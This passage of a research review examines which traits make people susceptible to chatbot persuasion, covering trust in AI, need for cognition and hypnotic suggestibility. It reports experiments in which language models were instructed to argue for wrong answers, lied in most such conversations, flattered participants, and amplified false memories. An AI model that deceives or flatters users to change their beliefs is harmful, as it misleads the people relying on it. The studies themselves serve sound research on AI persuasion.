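The study doesn't support the word "only" in the title. To show that chatbots persuade only susceptible people, researchers would have to find almost no effect on everyone else. Talk2AI had no control group that went without a conversation, so it can't measure the effect on anyone. Experiments with control groups suggest that chatbots also persuade less susceptible people. In the 2024 study of conspiracy theories, even the people the researchers estimated to be least affected moved by about 7 points.

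The measure of opinion change is also weak, because people are not reliable judges of how far a conversation has moved them. Carrillo and colleagues advise treating the answers as a sense of having been influenced, not as a direct measure of stable belief change. The answers also don't show the direction of the change, so a person who learned something true about the climate and a person who picked up a false idea about vaccines could both answer 70.

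Some of the trait results may arise because some people tend to agree with questionnaire statements whatever they say. Agreeing raises the score for almost all the statements in the trust scale and for four of the six about need for cognition. If people who tend to agree also push the opinion-change slider to the right, both traits will appear to predict persuasion. This can't easily explain the results for agreeableness and extraversion, because each of those scales has one statement where agreeing raises the score and one where agreeing lowers it.

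The figure of 34 per cent may be too high as well. The researchers divided the data into five parts and tested the forest on each part after training it on the other four. The data contain four rows for each person, one for each week, and the paper doesn't mention keeping a person's rows together. If the rows were split at random, over 99 per cent of test rows would have at least one other row from the same person in the training data. The forest could then use details such as age, education and household size to identify a participant, and predict an answer close to the one that person gave in another week. Its accuracy for people outside the training data could be much lower. Carrillo and colleagues have published their data and code, so other researchers can rerun the test with each person's rows kept together.

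A similar caution applies to their claim that persuasiveness depends on the match between chatbot and user. When they fitted a separate mixed model for each chatbot, the measured factors explained 23 to 26 per cent of the variance in reported opinion change, compared with 17 per cent in the full sample. Different traits may matter with different chatbots, but the extra fit could also be noise, because a model with dozens of predictors will usually fit a group of about 190 people more closely than a group of 770.

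### Agreeableness and extraversion across studies

If agreeable or extraverted people were easier to persuade in general, the pattern should appear in other studies. *Personalized to Persuade* is a useful comparison because it recorded a decision as well as a change in confidence. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang asked 407 people in the United Kingdom whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for flood barriers in a fictional city. Participants then talked with an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks. Of those who had first approved the budget, 54 to 60 per cent rejected it afterwards, depending on the assistant's style.

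| Study | Outcome | Agreeable people | Extraverted people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nai and colleagues | Switching sides after a counterargument, among those who moved | Less likely | More likely |
| Carrillo and colleagues | Self-reported opinion change | More | More |
| *Personalized to Persuade* | Loss of confidence in the experts | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| *Personalized to Persuade* | Rejecting the experts' budget | Less likely | No clear difference |
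| Cheng and colleagues | Effect of a sycophantic reply | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The results for extraversion are a mix of positive and null findings. Small effects could explain this, since a sample of 407 has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.14 or larger.

Agreeable people reported that a chatbot had changed their opinion more than others did, but they were less likely to change sides or act on its advice. Politeness may be one reason. Nai and colleagues suggest that agreeable people may soften an opinion to avoid conflict without being persuaded. A polite person might also overstate a conversation's influence when talking to a researcher. Janis and Hovland distinguished this kind of surface conformity from real opinion change. Still, the pattern is based on a few modest associations in very different studies, and in the flood experiment,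 sticking with the experts may also have been the agreeable thing to do.

### Is trust in AI a trait?

Trust in AI has a better record of predicting belief change than any of the Big Five traits. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in the 2024 conspiracy experiment, in a later experiment where the model was free to lie and, in an exploratory analysis, in the Canadian election study. These studies used random assignment and measured belief before and after the conversation, so they are stronger evidence than Talk2AI.

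But it isn't clear that trust in AI is a trait. When they registered, 69 of the 770 people in Talk2AI said they had never heard of language models like ChatGPT, so they couldn't already have had a lasting attitude to them. Carrillo and colleagues left these people out of their first check of the trust questionnaire for this reason. They also showed that the questionnaire measured the same thing from week to week, but that doesn't show that people kept their places when ranked by trust, which a trait requires. Participants answered the questionnaire before every session, so their later scores came after earlier conversations with the same chatbot. Feeling influenced by the chatbot may have raised their trust in it, as well as the reverse.

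The questionnaire covers more than trust in the ordinary sense. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, based it on two kinds of trust that psychologists had already studied between people. Cognitive trust is a judgement that someone is competent and reliable, while affective trust is more like an emotional bond. In the version used for Talk2AI, one statement is about trusting language models more than other people. Others are about feeling uncomfortable if access to the model were suddenly cut off, or spending a lot of time improving prompts. Someone could therefore score high because they are attached to a chatbot or use one a lot. The Talk2AI researchers dropped a statement about always keeping the final word for oneself because it didn't fit statistically with the others, though it may be the statement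 closest to what protects a person from a bad argument.

Talk2AI combined the two kinds of trust into one score, but they may work differently. In *Personalized to Persuade*, people who rated the assistant as more competent lost more confidence in the experts, while people with more emotional trust in it lost less. The two effects were almost equal in size, at 0.196 and −0.200 standard deviations. The two kinds of trust correlated at about 0.77, so most people high in one were high in the other, and for them the effects nearly cancelled out. By a rough calculation that ignores the other variables, either kind of trust alone would have correlated only weakly with persuasion (about 0.05, positive for competence and negative for emotional trust), and a single trust score would have predicted almost nothing. The result needs repeating, because opposite effects from two such similar measures can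 be a statistical accident and because participants rated their trust after making their decision.

Experience can change how persuasive people find an assistant within a single experiment. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants answered questions and then discussed some of them with a human or a language model that tried to persuade them of an answer. On the first question where the two disagreed, before participants had any track record to judge by, persuaders won them over 69 per cent of the time. A history of being helpful made human persuaders no more successful later on, but it raised the success of language models from 74 to 90 per cent. That rise was only just significant, though it was clearer in changes in confidence. The researchers conclude that trust mostly starts high and that people lose it rather than build it up, although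 the result for language models suggests that it can also grow. A fixed personality trait can't explain a change within the same people.

Trust doesn't always predict persuasion, either. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a 15-minute exercise in which people learn about language models by playing the part of one in training. The exercise made participants harder for an AI to persuade but didn't change how much they trusted AI, and trust had almost no relationship with persuasion (a standardised coefficient of 0.04). The exercise also raised their self-reported knowledge of AI, but that didn't predict persuasion either, so it's unclear why the exercise worked.

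An even shorter intervention may also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) warned participants in a few sentences that language models can sound confident while being wrong, and that someone may have instructed them to persuade or manipulate. One version also told participants which side the model had been instructed to take. A warning made little difference in *Just the Facts*, but participants in that experiment had less reason to resist because they heard mostly accurate evidence.

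## Cognitive style and the willingness to think an argument through

If a few sentences of warning can make people harder for an AI to persuade, some of them were probably accepting arguments whose flaws they could have noticed. People also differ in how closely they examine arguments when nobody warns them, and psychologists call such differences cognitive style. There is evidence that examining arguments closely protects people against a misleading chatbot, but that evidence is weaker and less consistent than one might expect.

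### Enjoying thought, stopping to think and being good at it

Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Questionnaires measure it by asking people whether they agree with statements such as (paraphrased) "I'd rather do something easy than something that will make me think hard". Agreeing with this one lowers the score. The score reflects what people say they like, so someone can score high and still reason badly.

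Cognitive reflection is the tendency to stop and check the first answer that comes to mind. In 2005, Shane Frederick published a short test of it, using puzzles that have an intuitive but wrong answer. In a similar puzzle, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and people are asked when the jar was half full. Many think of day 5, but the answer is day 9, because the starter doubles on the last day. Unlike on a questionnaire, people can't score well on such a test just by claiming to be thoughtful. But the puzzles take some arithmetic, and people who have seen one before may remember the trick.

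Someone with a high need for cognition enjoys thinking hard, but they can still score low on actively open-minded thinking if they do it only to defend what they already believe.

Intelligence is an ability, while the other three are mostly habits or preferences. Reasoning researchers often measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned facts. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested it with 13 questions in two minutes. In their first experiment, its correlation with need for cognition was no more than 0.18, so enjoying thinking is quite different from being good at it, at least on short tests like these.

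Most research on these traits concerns beliefs people already hold. *Reflective Thinking Predicts Lower Conspiracy Beliefs* (Yelbuz, Madan and Alper, 2022) pooled earlier studies and found an average correlation of about −0.19 between reflective thinking and belief in conspiracy theories. If both measures follow bell curves, about 44 of every 100 people who are above average in reflection are also above average in conspiracy belief, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. *Susceptibility to Online Misinformation* (Sultan and colleagues, 2024) combined the raw data from 31 experiments in which 11,561 Americans judged whether news was true or false. People who scored higher on analytical thinking were better at telling true news from false, while education made no clear difference.

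Neither study measured how far a conversation moves people, so they only make it plausible that reflective people would resist a misleading chatbot.

### An adviser that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Cameron Jones and colleagues, is the most direct test of whether people notice a bad AI adviser. It reports four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, logic, probability and general knowledge, rating their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 per cent. One question asked which way a helium balloon moves when the car it is in accelerates (it moves forwards). The questions were hard enough that people in the first experiment got only 49 per cent right, about the same as guessing.

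Each person then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers told it to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to lie. It built a track record over the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. It agreed with the participant's original answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two, so people couldn't judge it by how often it took their side. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with them, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to its answer.

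In the first two experiments, the fifth conversation was about an answer the participant was unsure of, and that answer was right for some participants and wrong for others. In the third, it was about the correct answer the participant was most sure of, so the adviser always argued for something false. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't.

| Experiment and final question | Correct answers shown? | Switched: adviser always right before | Switched: right half the time | Switched: never right |
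|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: an answer they were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: an answer they were unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: a right answer they were sure of | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: a right answer they were sure of | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

When people received no feedback, a model that had been wrong four times out of four still talked them out of a correct answer 48 per cent of the time. They had been about 95 per cent confident in those answers, and the researchers estimate that only about 3 per cent would have switched by chance. The 48 per cent figure comes from a single group of roughly 50 students, so the true rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower. It was not significantly different from the 38 per cent rate for a model that had always been right.

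Feedback helped people distrust a bad adviser, but it also made them more likely to follow a previously accurate one when it was wrong. When students could see that the adviser had been right four times in a row, 67 per cent followed its false answer to the fifth question.

The students could tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent. In the third experiment, those who got no feedback sided with the adviser in 81 per cent of early disagreements when it was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. But they didn't conclude that the adviser was unreliable. This matters for cognitive style because a person can examine each argument carefully without ever asking whether its source is worth listening to.

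In the third experiment, 42 per cent of participants who had a conversation switched answers in the final round, compared with 17 per cent of those who saw only a line stating that the other answer was correct. So most of the persuasion seems to have come from what the model wrote, which a thoughtful person can examine.

### The Susceptibility to Persuasion scale

After the conversations, participants in the first three experiments filled in the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, which Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018) developed in *We will make you like our research* to measure what makes people comply with scams. They reasoned that a scam works much like an advertisement, except that the offer is illegal or exploitative. They gathered well over a hundred statements from nine existing questionnaires about impulsiveness, consumer behaviour and social pressure, and used answers from 779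 online workers, nearly half of them born in India, to remove the statements that worked badly.

The final version has 54 statements in ten subscales:

| What the subscales cover | Subscales |
|---|---|
| Thought and restraint | Need for cognition, premeditation (considering future consequences), self-control |
| Appetite for risk and novelty | Sensation seeking, risk preferences |
| Other people and consistency | Social influence, need for consistency |
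| Consumer attitudes | Attitude towards advertising, need for uniqueness, avoiding similarity to others |

The whole scale has a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.95, but with 54 statements, an average correlation of only about 0.25 between statements is enough to produce that. So the scale could easily contain several separate traits, only one or two of which matter in a given situation.

Jones and colleagues found roughly that. In each experiment alone, the scale was only weakly and inconsistently related to persuasion. When they pooled the three experiments, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 3.9 percentage points more success for the adviser and 3.0 points more movement in confidence towards the adviser's answer. The need-for-cognition subscale accounted for most of this. People one standard deviation lower in need for cognition were also 3.9 points more likely to give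 in. The two 3.9-point figures largely describe the same effect, so adding them would be a mistake.

Of the ten subscales, only need for cognition remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and only for the change in confidence. Its result for switching answers fell just short of significance (p = 0.054). The results for a favourable attitude to advertising and a lack of premeditation were in the expected direction but were not significant after correction.

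An effect of 3.9 points is small, equivalent to a correlation a little under 0.1 on a yes-or-no outcome like this one. Two people one standard deviation above and below average in need for cognition would differ by about 8 points in their chance of giving in. By comparison, telling people the correct answers cut the always-wrong adviser's success in the third experiment by 27 points. But a single conversation is a noisy measure of persuadability, and a small difference in each conversation could add up for someone who consults a chatbot every day.

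The result also calls for caution because participants described themselves after the conversations, and someone who has just lost several arguments or learned that they were wrong may feel less fond of hard thinking. In addition, the analysis adjusted for whether the adviser was right, but that doesn't test whether need for cognition protects people from wrong advice in particular, because someone who stubbornly resists right and wrong advice equally doesn't become more accurate.

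Participants who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability were more confident in their original answers and more often right, but they were no harder to persuade. In probability, they may have been slightly easier to persuade. Jones and colleagues suggest that knowing a subject may matter less than being willing to think carefully about the argument. That may be true of undergraduates, but only 3 per cent of the ratings were "advanced", so we can infer little about whether a chatbot could persuade a physicist to reject basic physics.

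### Who follows a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave studied a situation closer to everyday use, in which people choose whether to ask the AI. They define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish this from handing over part of a task while still thinking about the result, as when someone uses a calculator and notices that the total looks wrong.

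Participants in the three experiments worked through seven cognitive-reflection puzzles. Most had a chatbot beside each puzzle, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions, randomly assigned for each person and puzzle, made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without a chatbot got 46 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with one got 71 per cent right when it was accurate and 32 per cent when it was faulty, even though they consulted it on only about half the puzzles. When they consulted a faulty chatbot, they followed it 80 per cent of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised their confidence by about 12 points, although half its answers were wrong.

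Because the chatbot's accuracy varied at random, Shaw and Nave could test whether a trait changed the effect of good and bad advice. Across 1,372 people, the odds of a correct answer were about 16 times higher when the chatbot was accurate than when it was faulty. A larger ratio means that a person's success depended more heavily on the chatbot's. By a rough calculation from their results, the ratio changes like this for someone one standard deviation above average on a trait:

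| Trait one standard deviation above average | Odds ratio between accurate and faulty advice |
|---|---|
| None (an average person) | 16 |
| Trust in AI | 45 |
| Need for cognition | 13 |
| Fluid intelligence | 11 |

Trust in AI was again the strongest predictor. Need for cognition and fluid intelligence were both protective, but the effect of need for cognition was small and the statistical evidence for it was modest (p = 0.032).

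Need for cognition and fluid intelligence may protect people in different ways. In the first experiment, people with a higher need for cognition used the chatbot less, but once they had asked it, they weren't reliably better at rejecting wrong answers. People with higher fluid intelligence were much better at rejecting them. In the second experiment, people who used the chatbot once or never had a higher need for cognition than those who used it more, but the two groups' intelligence scores were almost identical. So people who enjoy thinking may be safer mainly because they'd rather solve the puzzle themselves. That preference wouldn't help someone already in a long conversation with a chatbot, and it also means missing the chatbot's correct answers.

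The pooled data give more support to need for cognition as a protective trait. Among people who had asked a faulty chatbot, a higher score was associated with lower odds of following its answer relative to rejecting it and getting the puzzle right. But getting the puzzle right also takes ability, so this comparison doesn't isolate the willingness to question an answer.

Circumstances also made a large difference. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong answers they had requested from the AI, compared with 20 per cent among other participants. Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, so their separate effects are unknown. People who would otherwise accept a wrong answer might still catch it when being right matters to them.

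Because the puzzles were the task itself, this research can't show whether cognitive reflection, as a trait, predicts vulnerability to belief change. To test that, researchers would need to measure reflection separately, before people talk to an AI about something else.

### Why thoughtful people sometimes report more change

The four-week Italian study found the opposite, with people higher in need for cognition reporting that chatbot conversations had changed their opinions more. One possible reason is that it measured a different outcome. Switching to a false answer is a mistake, but reporting on a slider that a conversation changed your opinion may just mean that you took it seriously. Someone who spent ten minutes considering an objection might put the slider at 40 and still hold their original view, while someone who barely read the replies might leave it at 0.

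How the trait is measured may also be part of the problem. Carrillo and colleagues treated their six need-for-cognition statements as reflecting two factors, so a single score may blend them.

Another explanation is that thoughtful people should change their minds when the arguments are good. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo built this idea into their elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion from the 1980s. According to the theory, people who think carefully about a message respond mainly to the quality of its arguments, while people who don't are more influenced by surface cues, such as how expert or likeable the speaker seems.

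Suppose a strong argument moves people with a high need for cognition by 9 points and a weak one moves them by 1, while people with a low need for cognition move by 6 and 4. Averaged across the two arguments, both groups move by 5 points. Researchers who used only strong arguments would conclude that enjoying thought makes people easier to persuade, and those who used only weak ones would conclude the opposite. With an even mixture, they would find no difference between the groups.

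The Italian chatbots did not have to defend a false position, so many of their arguments may have been reasonable. The explanation also fits the finding that people high in actively open-minded thinking gave up more of a conspiracy belief when a chatbot argued against it with accurate evidence. It remains a guess for the Italian results because nobody rated the quality of those chatbots' arguments. A proper test would measure people's need for cognition, then randomly give them strong or weak arguments for true or false claims.

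Even if the explanation is right, it is less reassuring than it seems, because chatbots can make false claims look well supported. How much careful reading helps probably depends on the claim. Anyone who works backwards from day 10 in the sourdough puzzle can see that day 5 is impossible, and when GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5 in the adviser experiments, it conceded in 54 per cent of conversations. But another question asked whether lightning or plane crashes kill more people each year, and reflection alone cannot expose an invented statistic. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which replaced it in the fourth experiment, made false statements in 94 per cent of the conversations in which they had to defend a wrong answer.

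The fourth experiment also suggests that listeners get fewer clues that an argument is false when it comes from AI than when it comes from a person. In the final conversation, human advisers persuaded 65 per cent of people when arguing for the truth and 33 per cent when arguing for a false answer. For GPT-5 the figures were 78 and 63 per cent, and the difference wasn't quite significant. Human advisers did worst when they had to defend a false answer they had initially rejected. Listeners may notice when a speaker finds an argument hard to make, and a language model may not have that difficulty.

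Flattery and other social tactics may still matter. Across the four experiments, an AI adviser that complimented the other person's reasoning was more likely to win, even when the compliment came in its opening message. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so this link may partly reflect which people already seemed ready to agree.

### Believing what an AI predicts about you

A thoughtful disposition makes little difference when there is no argument to think about. In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 people completed made-up astrology and personality assessments and played a simulated investment game. Each person then read fictitious predictions about their future as an investor, supposedly from an AI, from astrology and from personality psychology. Half the participants, chosen at random, received favourable predictions, and the other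 half received unfavourable ones. They all rated how valid, reliable, useful and personal the predictions seemed on seven-point scales.

People found the AI's predictions fairly convincing. The baseline group, women with a bachelor's degree who received a favourable prediction, rated its validity at about 5.1. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower than AI, and personality psychology scored about the same as AI.

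The researchers combined cognitive reflection and need for cognition into one score, and expected analytic people to believe the AI more, perhaps because AI seems more scientific than astrology. They found no significant effect on perceived validity. The estimate was an increase of 0.13 points for each point of the score, and the margin of error almost ruled out a decrease. The estimated effects on reliability and usefulness were close to zero. Combining the two measures could hide a difference between them, since cognitive reflection is measured by performance on a test, while need for cognition is a preference for thinking.

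Belief in the paranormal was a much stronger predictor. People who scored one standard deviation higher on it rated the AI's predictions about 0.4 points more valid. They also rated the personality predictions higher by about as much, and the astrology predictions by more. People who believed one source also tended to believe the others. The trait seems to go with a general readiness to accept predictions about oneself, rather than a special vulnerability to AI.

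In Lee and colleagues' experiment, participants rated a prediction with no facts to check it against and no reasoning to fault. Many questions people ask chatbots about themselves are like this, such as whether a dream means something or whether they have an unusual gift. Although the experiment didn't involve conversations or measure belief change, it suggests that enjoying puzzles and being good at them may be little help with such questions. People rated favourable predictions as 1.19 points more valid than unfavourable ones, a bigger difference than went with a standard deviation of paranormal belief.

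## Hypnotic suggestibility and absorption

Some beliefs rest mainly on how an experience felt, and people differ in how much another person's words can make them feel. When a hypnotist says that their arm is turning to iron, some people find they can't bend it, while others notice no change. Research on hypnosis mostly suggests that the first group wouldn't also believe whatever a chatbot wrote, because responding to a suggestion and accepting a claim seem to be largely separate tendencies. Absorption, the tendency to become fully engrossed in perceived or imagined experiences, is a more plausible predictor of belief change, but nobody seems to have tested either trait in chatbot users.

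### How psychologists test hypnotic suggestibility

Hypnotic suggestibility is how strongly a person responds to suggestions for movements, perceptions or memory changes that feel involuntary. A test usually begins with an induction, a script of instructions to relax and concentrate on the hypnotist's words. The hypnotist then makes a fixed series of suggestions and notes which ones work.

The best-known test for individuals is Form C of the Stanford Hypnotic Susceptibility Scale. *Hypnotizability and Disordered Personality Styles in Cluster A Personality Disorders* describes its 12 suggestions. Two involve movement, such as a hand sinking as if it held something heavy. Two are challenges, where the person tries to do something the hypnotist has just said they can't, such as bending a stiff arm. The other eight involve perception, memory or thinking, such as hearing a mosquito that isn't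 there. The hypnotist gives one point for each response that meets a set standard. The Harvard Group Scale of Hypnotic Susceptibility adapts the method for groups, whose members score themselves afterwards. Its suggestions include being unable to pull one's fingers apart and being annoyed by an imaginary fly.

A newer test, the Phenomenological Control Scale, leaves out hypnosis and presents the suggestions as a test of a person's ability to create experiences. Schiltenwolf, Schreiter and Lush (2026), in *Norms for a German version of the Phenomenological Control Scale*, gave it online to 299 German speakers, who rated how strongly they had felt each effect:

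| Suggestion | Average rating (0 to 5) |
|---|---|
| A heavy object is pulling your hand down | 3.6 |
| A magnetic force is drawing your hands together | 3.1 |
| Your arm is too stiff to bend | 2.9 |
| You can't lift your arm from your lap | 2.5 |
| You can taste something sweet, or something sour | 1.9 |
| There is a mosquito near you | 1.5 |
| You can't remember anything from the session so far | 1.2 |
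| You will press the space bar six times later and forget that anyone told you to | 0.8 |
| "Happy Birthday" is playing | 0.6 |
| There are two balls on the screen (there are three) | 0.3 |

Most people can feel some pull between their hands, but very few fail to see a ball in plain view. Total scores averaged 1.8 (standard deviation 0.7) and roughly followed a bell curve. The totals mainly reflect the arm and hand suggestions. The stiff arm correlated at 0.60 with the rest of the scale, but the imaginary music correlated at only 0.23 and the missing ball at 0.19, partly because so few people experienced them. Hearing music that isn't playing is closer than a stiff arm to what worries people about AI and delusions, so the total score is a poor measure of the experiences that matter most here.

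According to *Hypnosis as a Mechanism of Emotion Regulation and Self-Integration*, about 10 to 15 per cent of people are highly suggestible and a similar share have low suggestibility. In *Taxometric evidence for a dimensional latent structure of hypnotic suggestibility*, Reshetnikov and Terhune (2022) tested statistically for a separate type of hypnotisable person and found a continuous range instead, so any cut-off for "highly suggestible" is chosen for convenience.

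Hypnotic suggestibility scores are unusually stable. In 1989 Carlo Piccione, Ernest Hilgard and Philip Zimbardo reported on 50 former Stanford students who had retaken the test after 25 years. Their old and new scores correlated at 0.71, which means that about 75 of every 100 people who scored above average the first time would do so again. Hypnotic suggestibility is therefore much more clearly a trait than trust in AI is.

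Hypnotic suggestibility is also hard to guess from a person's other traits. *The Japanese version of the Phenomenological Control Scale* describes its links with personality as weak or absent, and *Correlates of Hypnotic Susceptibility* (1964) reached a similar conclusion about the personality questionnaires of its day. In the 1964 report, a person's attitude to hypnosis and whether they expected it to work on them did seem to matter.

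### Producing an experience and accepting an argument

*Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia* (Lush, Botan and colleagues, 2020) calls the ability behind these responses phenomenological control. In their theory, a person who responds to a suggestion produces the experience the situation seems to call for, without realising they are producing it. For example, someone whose arm stiffens in response to a suggestion might be tensing opposing muscles and imagining an iron bar. Because they don't notice that they are doing this deliberately, the stiffness seems to happen to them. They aren't faking, and Lush and colleagues distinguish the response from compliance.

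Accepting an argument is different from responding to a hypnotic suggestion. In the 2024 conspiracy experiment, people lowered their belief because the chatbot gave them evidence, without needing any unusual experience. A person whose arm stiffens at a hypnotist's suggestion has an unusual experience but usually forms no new belief about the arm, such as that it's made of iron. If asked, they would probably explain that the hypnotist had suggested the stiffness. So a high score on the Stanford scale is no direct reason to expect someone to accept a bad argument about vaccines. The trait might matter more if a chatbot suggested an experience, such as a presence in the room, and the person then took that experience as proof.

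A chatbot wouldn't have to hypnotise anyone for this to happen. Lush and colleagues put the benefit of an induction at only about 10 per cent. The psychologist John Kihlstrom thinks inductions matter more. In Cosmic Pancakes' *John F Kihlstrom Interview (Part 2)*, he cites a 1961 experiment with 17 suggestions in which an induction raised responses by 0.8 standard deviations. The two figures use different units and may not conflict. Scores with and without an induction correlated at 0.79 in the 1961 experiment, so largely the same people responded in both conditions.

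Lush and colleagues also tested whether people use this ability without an explicit suggestion. When 404 people watched videos of apparently painful events, those higher in hypnotic suggestibility reported feeling more pain themselves, with a correlation of 0.26. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter brushes a person's hidden hand and a visible fake hand at the same time, and many people begin to feel that the fake hand is theirs. Among about 350 people, the more suggestible ones felt this more strongly, with a correlation of the same size. The researchers suggest that participants pick up what they are supposed to feel from the experiment's set-up. They tried to test this by giving instructions meant to change participants' expectations, but the instructions didn't clearly do so, so the evidence is only correlational.

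Experimenters usually compare brushing the two hands in time with brushing them out of time, which should produce little illusion. More suggestible people gave higher ratings in both conditions (*b*₂ in the earlier equation). In the group the researchers had chosen in advance for this test, suggestibility showed no relationship with the difference between the conditions (*b*₃), though the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. Lush and colleagues argue that brushing out of time also carries an implied suggestion, so it isn't a proper control. Chatbot experiments could have the same problem, because a person who expects conversations with an AI to feel uncanny might find the neutral control chatbot uncanny too.

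### Leading questions, placebos and persuasion

Psychologists use the word "suggestibility" for several tendencies that have surprisingly little to do with one another:

| Tendency | Typical test | Link with hypnotic suggestibility |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to suggestions without hypnosis | The same suggestions, with no induction | Strong (0.79) |
| Interrogative suggestibility | Leading questions about a story | Weak or none |
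| Placebo response | Relief after a dummy treatment | Little or none |
| Conformity | Going along with other people's wrong answers | Weak or none |
| Persuadability | Change of opinion after a message | Weak or none |

Interrogative suggestibility is the tendency to accept leading questions and to change answers under social pressure. The psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson published a scale to measure it in 1984, with police interviews in mind. The examiner reads out a short story and asks 20 questions, 15 of which are misleading. If the story mentioned a dog but not its colour, for example, a misleading question might ask whether the dog was black or brown. The number of misleading questions a person goes along with is their "yield" score. The examiner then says that some answers were wrong and repeats the questions. The number of answers that change is the "shift" score.

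*Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls* summarises the theory behind the scale, which holds that people are open to a leading question when they are uncertain, trust the questioner and feel that they ought to be able to answer. They can still protect themselves by answering "don't know". People who ask a chatbot about a half-remembered event may well be uncertain and trusting, and a chatbot that asks "What did he do after he threatened you?" suggests to them that there was a threat.

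An experiment on false memories comes closest to testing this with AI. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), 200 people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions about it, five of which were misleading. A chatbot based on a language model produced 1.7 times as many immediate false memories as a survey with the same misleading questions. One likely reason is that the chatbot confirmed people's mistaken answers and elaborated on them. People who knew less about chatbots but more about AI in general were more susceptible, as were people more interested in criminal investigations. These are differences in experience and interests, so we can't infer from them whether people who yield to a human examiner also yield more to a chatbot.

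People who are prone to hallucinations seem to yield more to a human examiner. Daniel and Mason (2015), in *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation*, screened 562 university students and staff and tested 24 people from the top 10 per cent for hallucination proneness and 22 from the bottom 20 per cent. On average, the prone group went along with 4.46 of 15 misleading questions about a story, compared with 2.18 in the other group, although both groups remembered the story about equally well. The gap is about 0.9 standard deviations, but comparing two extremes makes a relationship look stronger than it is across the whole population. The prone group was also younger and more anxious, and everyone took the test soon after 25 minutes alone in the dark.

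Interrogative and hypnotic suggestibility seem to be separate. Polczyk tested 115 people in *Factor structure of suggestibility revisited* and found two uncorrelated groups of tests. In one, the person knows that someone is making a suggestion, as in hypnosis. In the other, the influence is hidden, as in a leading question. But when 110 college students in another study took nine tests that included hypnosis, leading questions, placebos, conformity and persuasion, the results didn't fall into two or three groups. Hypnotic suggestibility was not strongly related to any of the other measures, though a study of that size could easily miss a correlation of 0.2.

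So it's doubtful that hypnotisable people are easier to persuade. R. K. Moore had already compared hypnotic suggestibility with tests of social influence, including persuasion, in 1964 and found little connection. None of these studies used anything like a long conversation with a chatbot, but if hypnotisable people were generally gullible, researchers should have found some sign of it by now.

The evidence on placebos is more mixed. *The Prefrontal Cortex and Suggestion* reports that placebo response and hypnotic suggestibility don't correlate, and suggests that placebo response depends more on what people expect. *The High-Risk Model of Threat Perception* argues that hypnotic suggestibility does affect placebo response, and cites a trial of 117 multiple sclerosis patients in which placebo responders scored higher on absorption. Both could be right, because absorption and hypnotic suggestibility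 overlap much less than people once thought.

### Absorption and its uncertain link with hypnosis

Auke Tellegen and Gilbert Atkinson introduced absorption in 1974, while looking for a personality trait that hypnotisable people share. They described it as a disposition to have episodes of "total" attention, in which one thing takes up all of a person's capacity to perceive, imagine and think. The questionnaire that grew out of their work, the Tellegen Absorption Scale, asks whether statements like these (paraphrased) are true of you:

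- I like watching clouds change shape.
- I can get so caught up in music that I don't notice anything else.
- I can imagine some things so vividly that they hold my attention like a good film.
- I sometimes feel the presence of someone who isn't physically there.

A high score is not a concern in itself, since many of the statements describe ordinary pleasures. Absorption overlaps with fantasy proneness, a tendency to spend a lot of time in vivid daydreams and make-believe. Daniel and Mason measured fantasy proneness with a separate questionnaire of 25 yes-or-no items.

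The link between absorption and hypnotic suggestibility, which researchers long considered the only dependable one for any personality trait, depends on where people fill in the questionnaire. In *Absorption, hypnotizability and context*, Barnier and McConkey (1999) gave some people the absorption scale with other questionnaires about imagery and imagination, and gave others the scale on its own at the start of an ordinary class. The correlation with hypnotic suggestibility was 0.24 in the first setting and 0.09 in the second, so the two traits shared only about 6 per cent of their variation in the first and less than 1 per cent in the second.

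One explanation is that people who have just told a hypnosis researcher how deeply they lose themselves in music come to expect that hypnosis will work on them, and then respond more. *Contextual influences on the relationship between absorption and hypnotic ability* reports the same effect of setting in 88 students but expresses doubt about this explanation. Barnier and McConkey suggest instead that an imaginative setting draws out the imaginative side of people's personalities. Either way, giving people an absorption questionnaire just before a mystical conversation with a chatbot might strengthen the relationship the researchers were trying to measure. It would be better to give the questionnaire on another day, as part of what looks like a different study.

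### Prayer, spirits, psychedelics and a dark room

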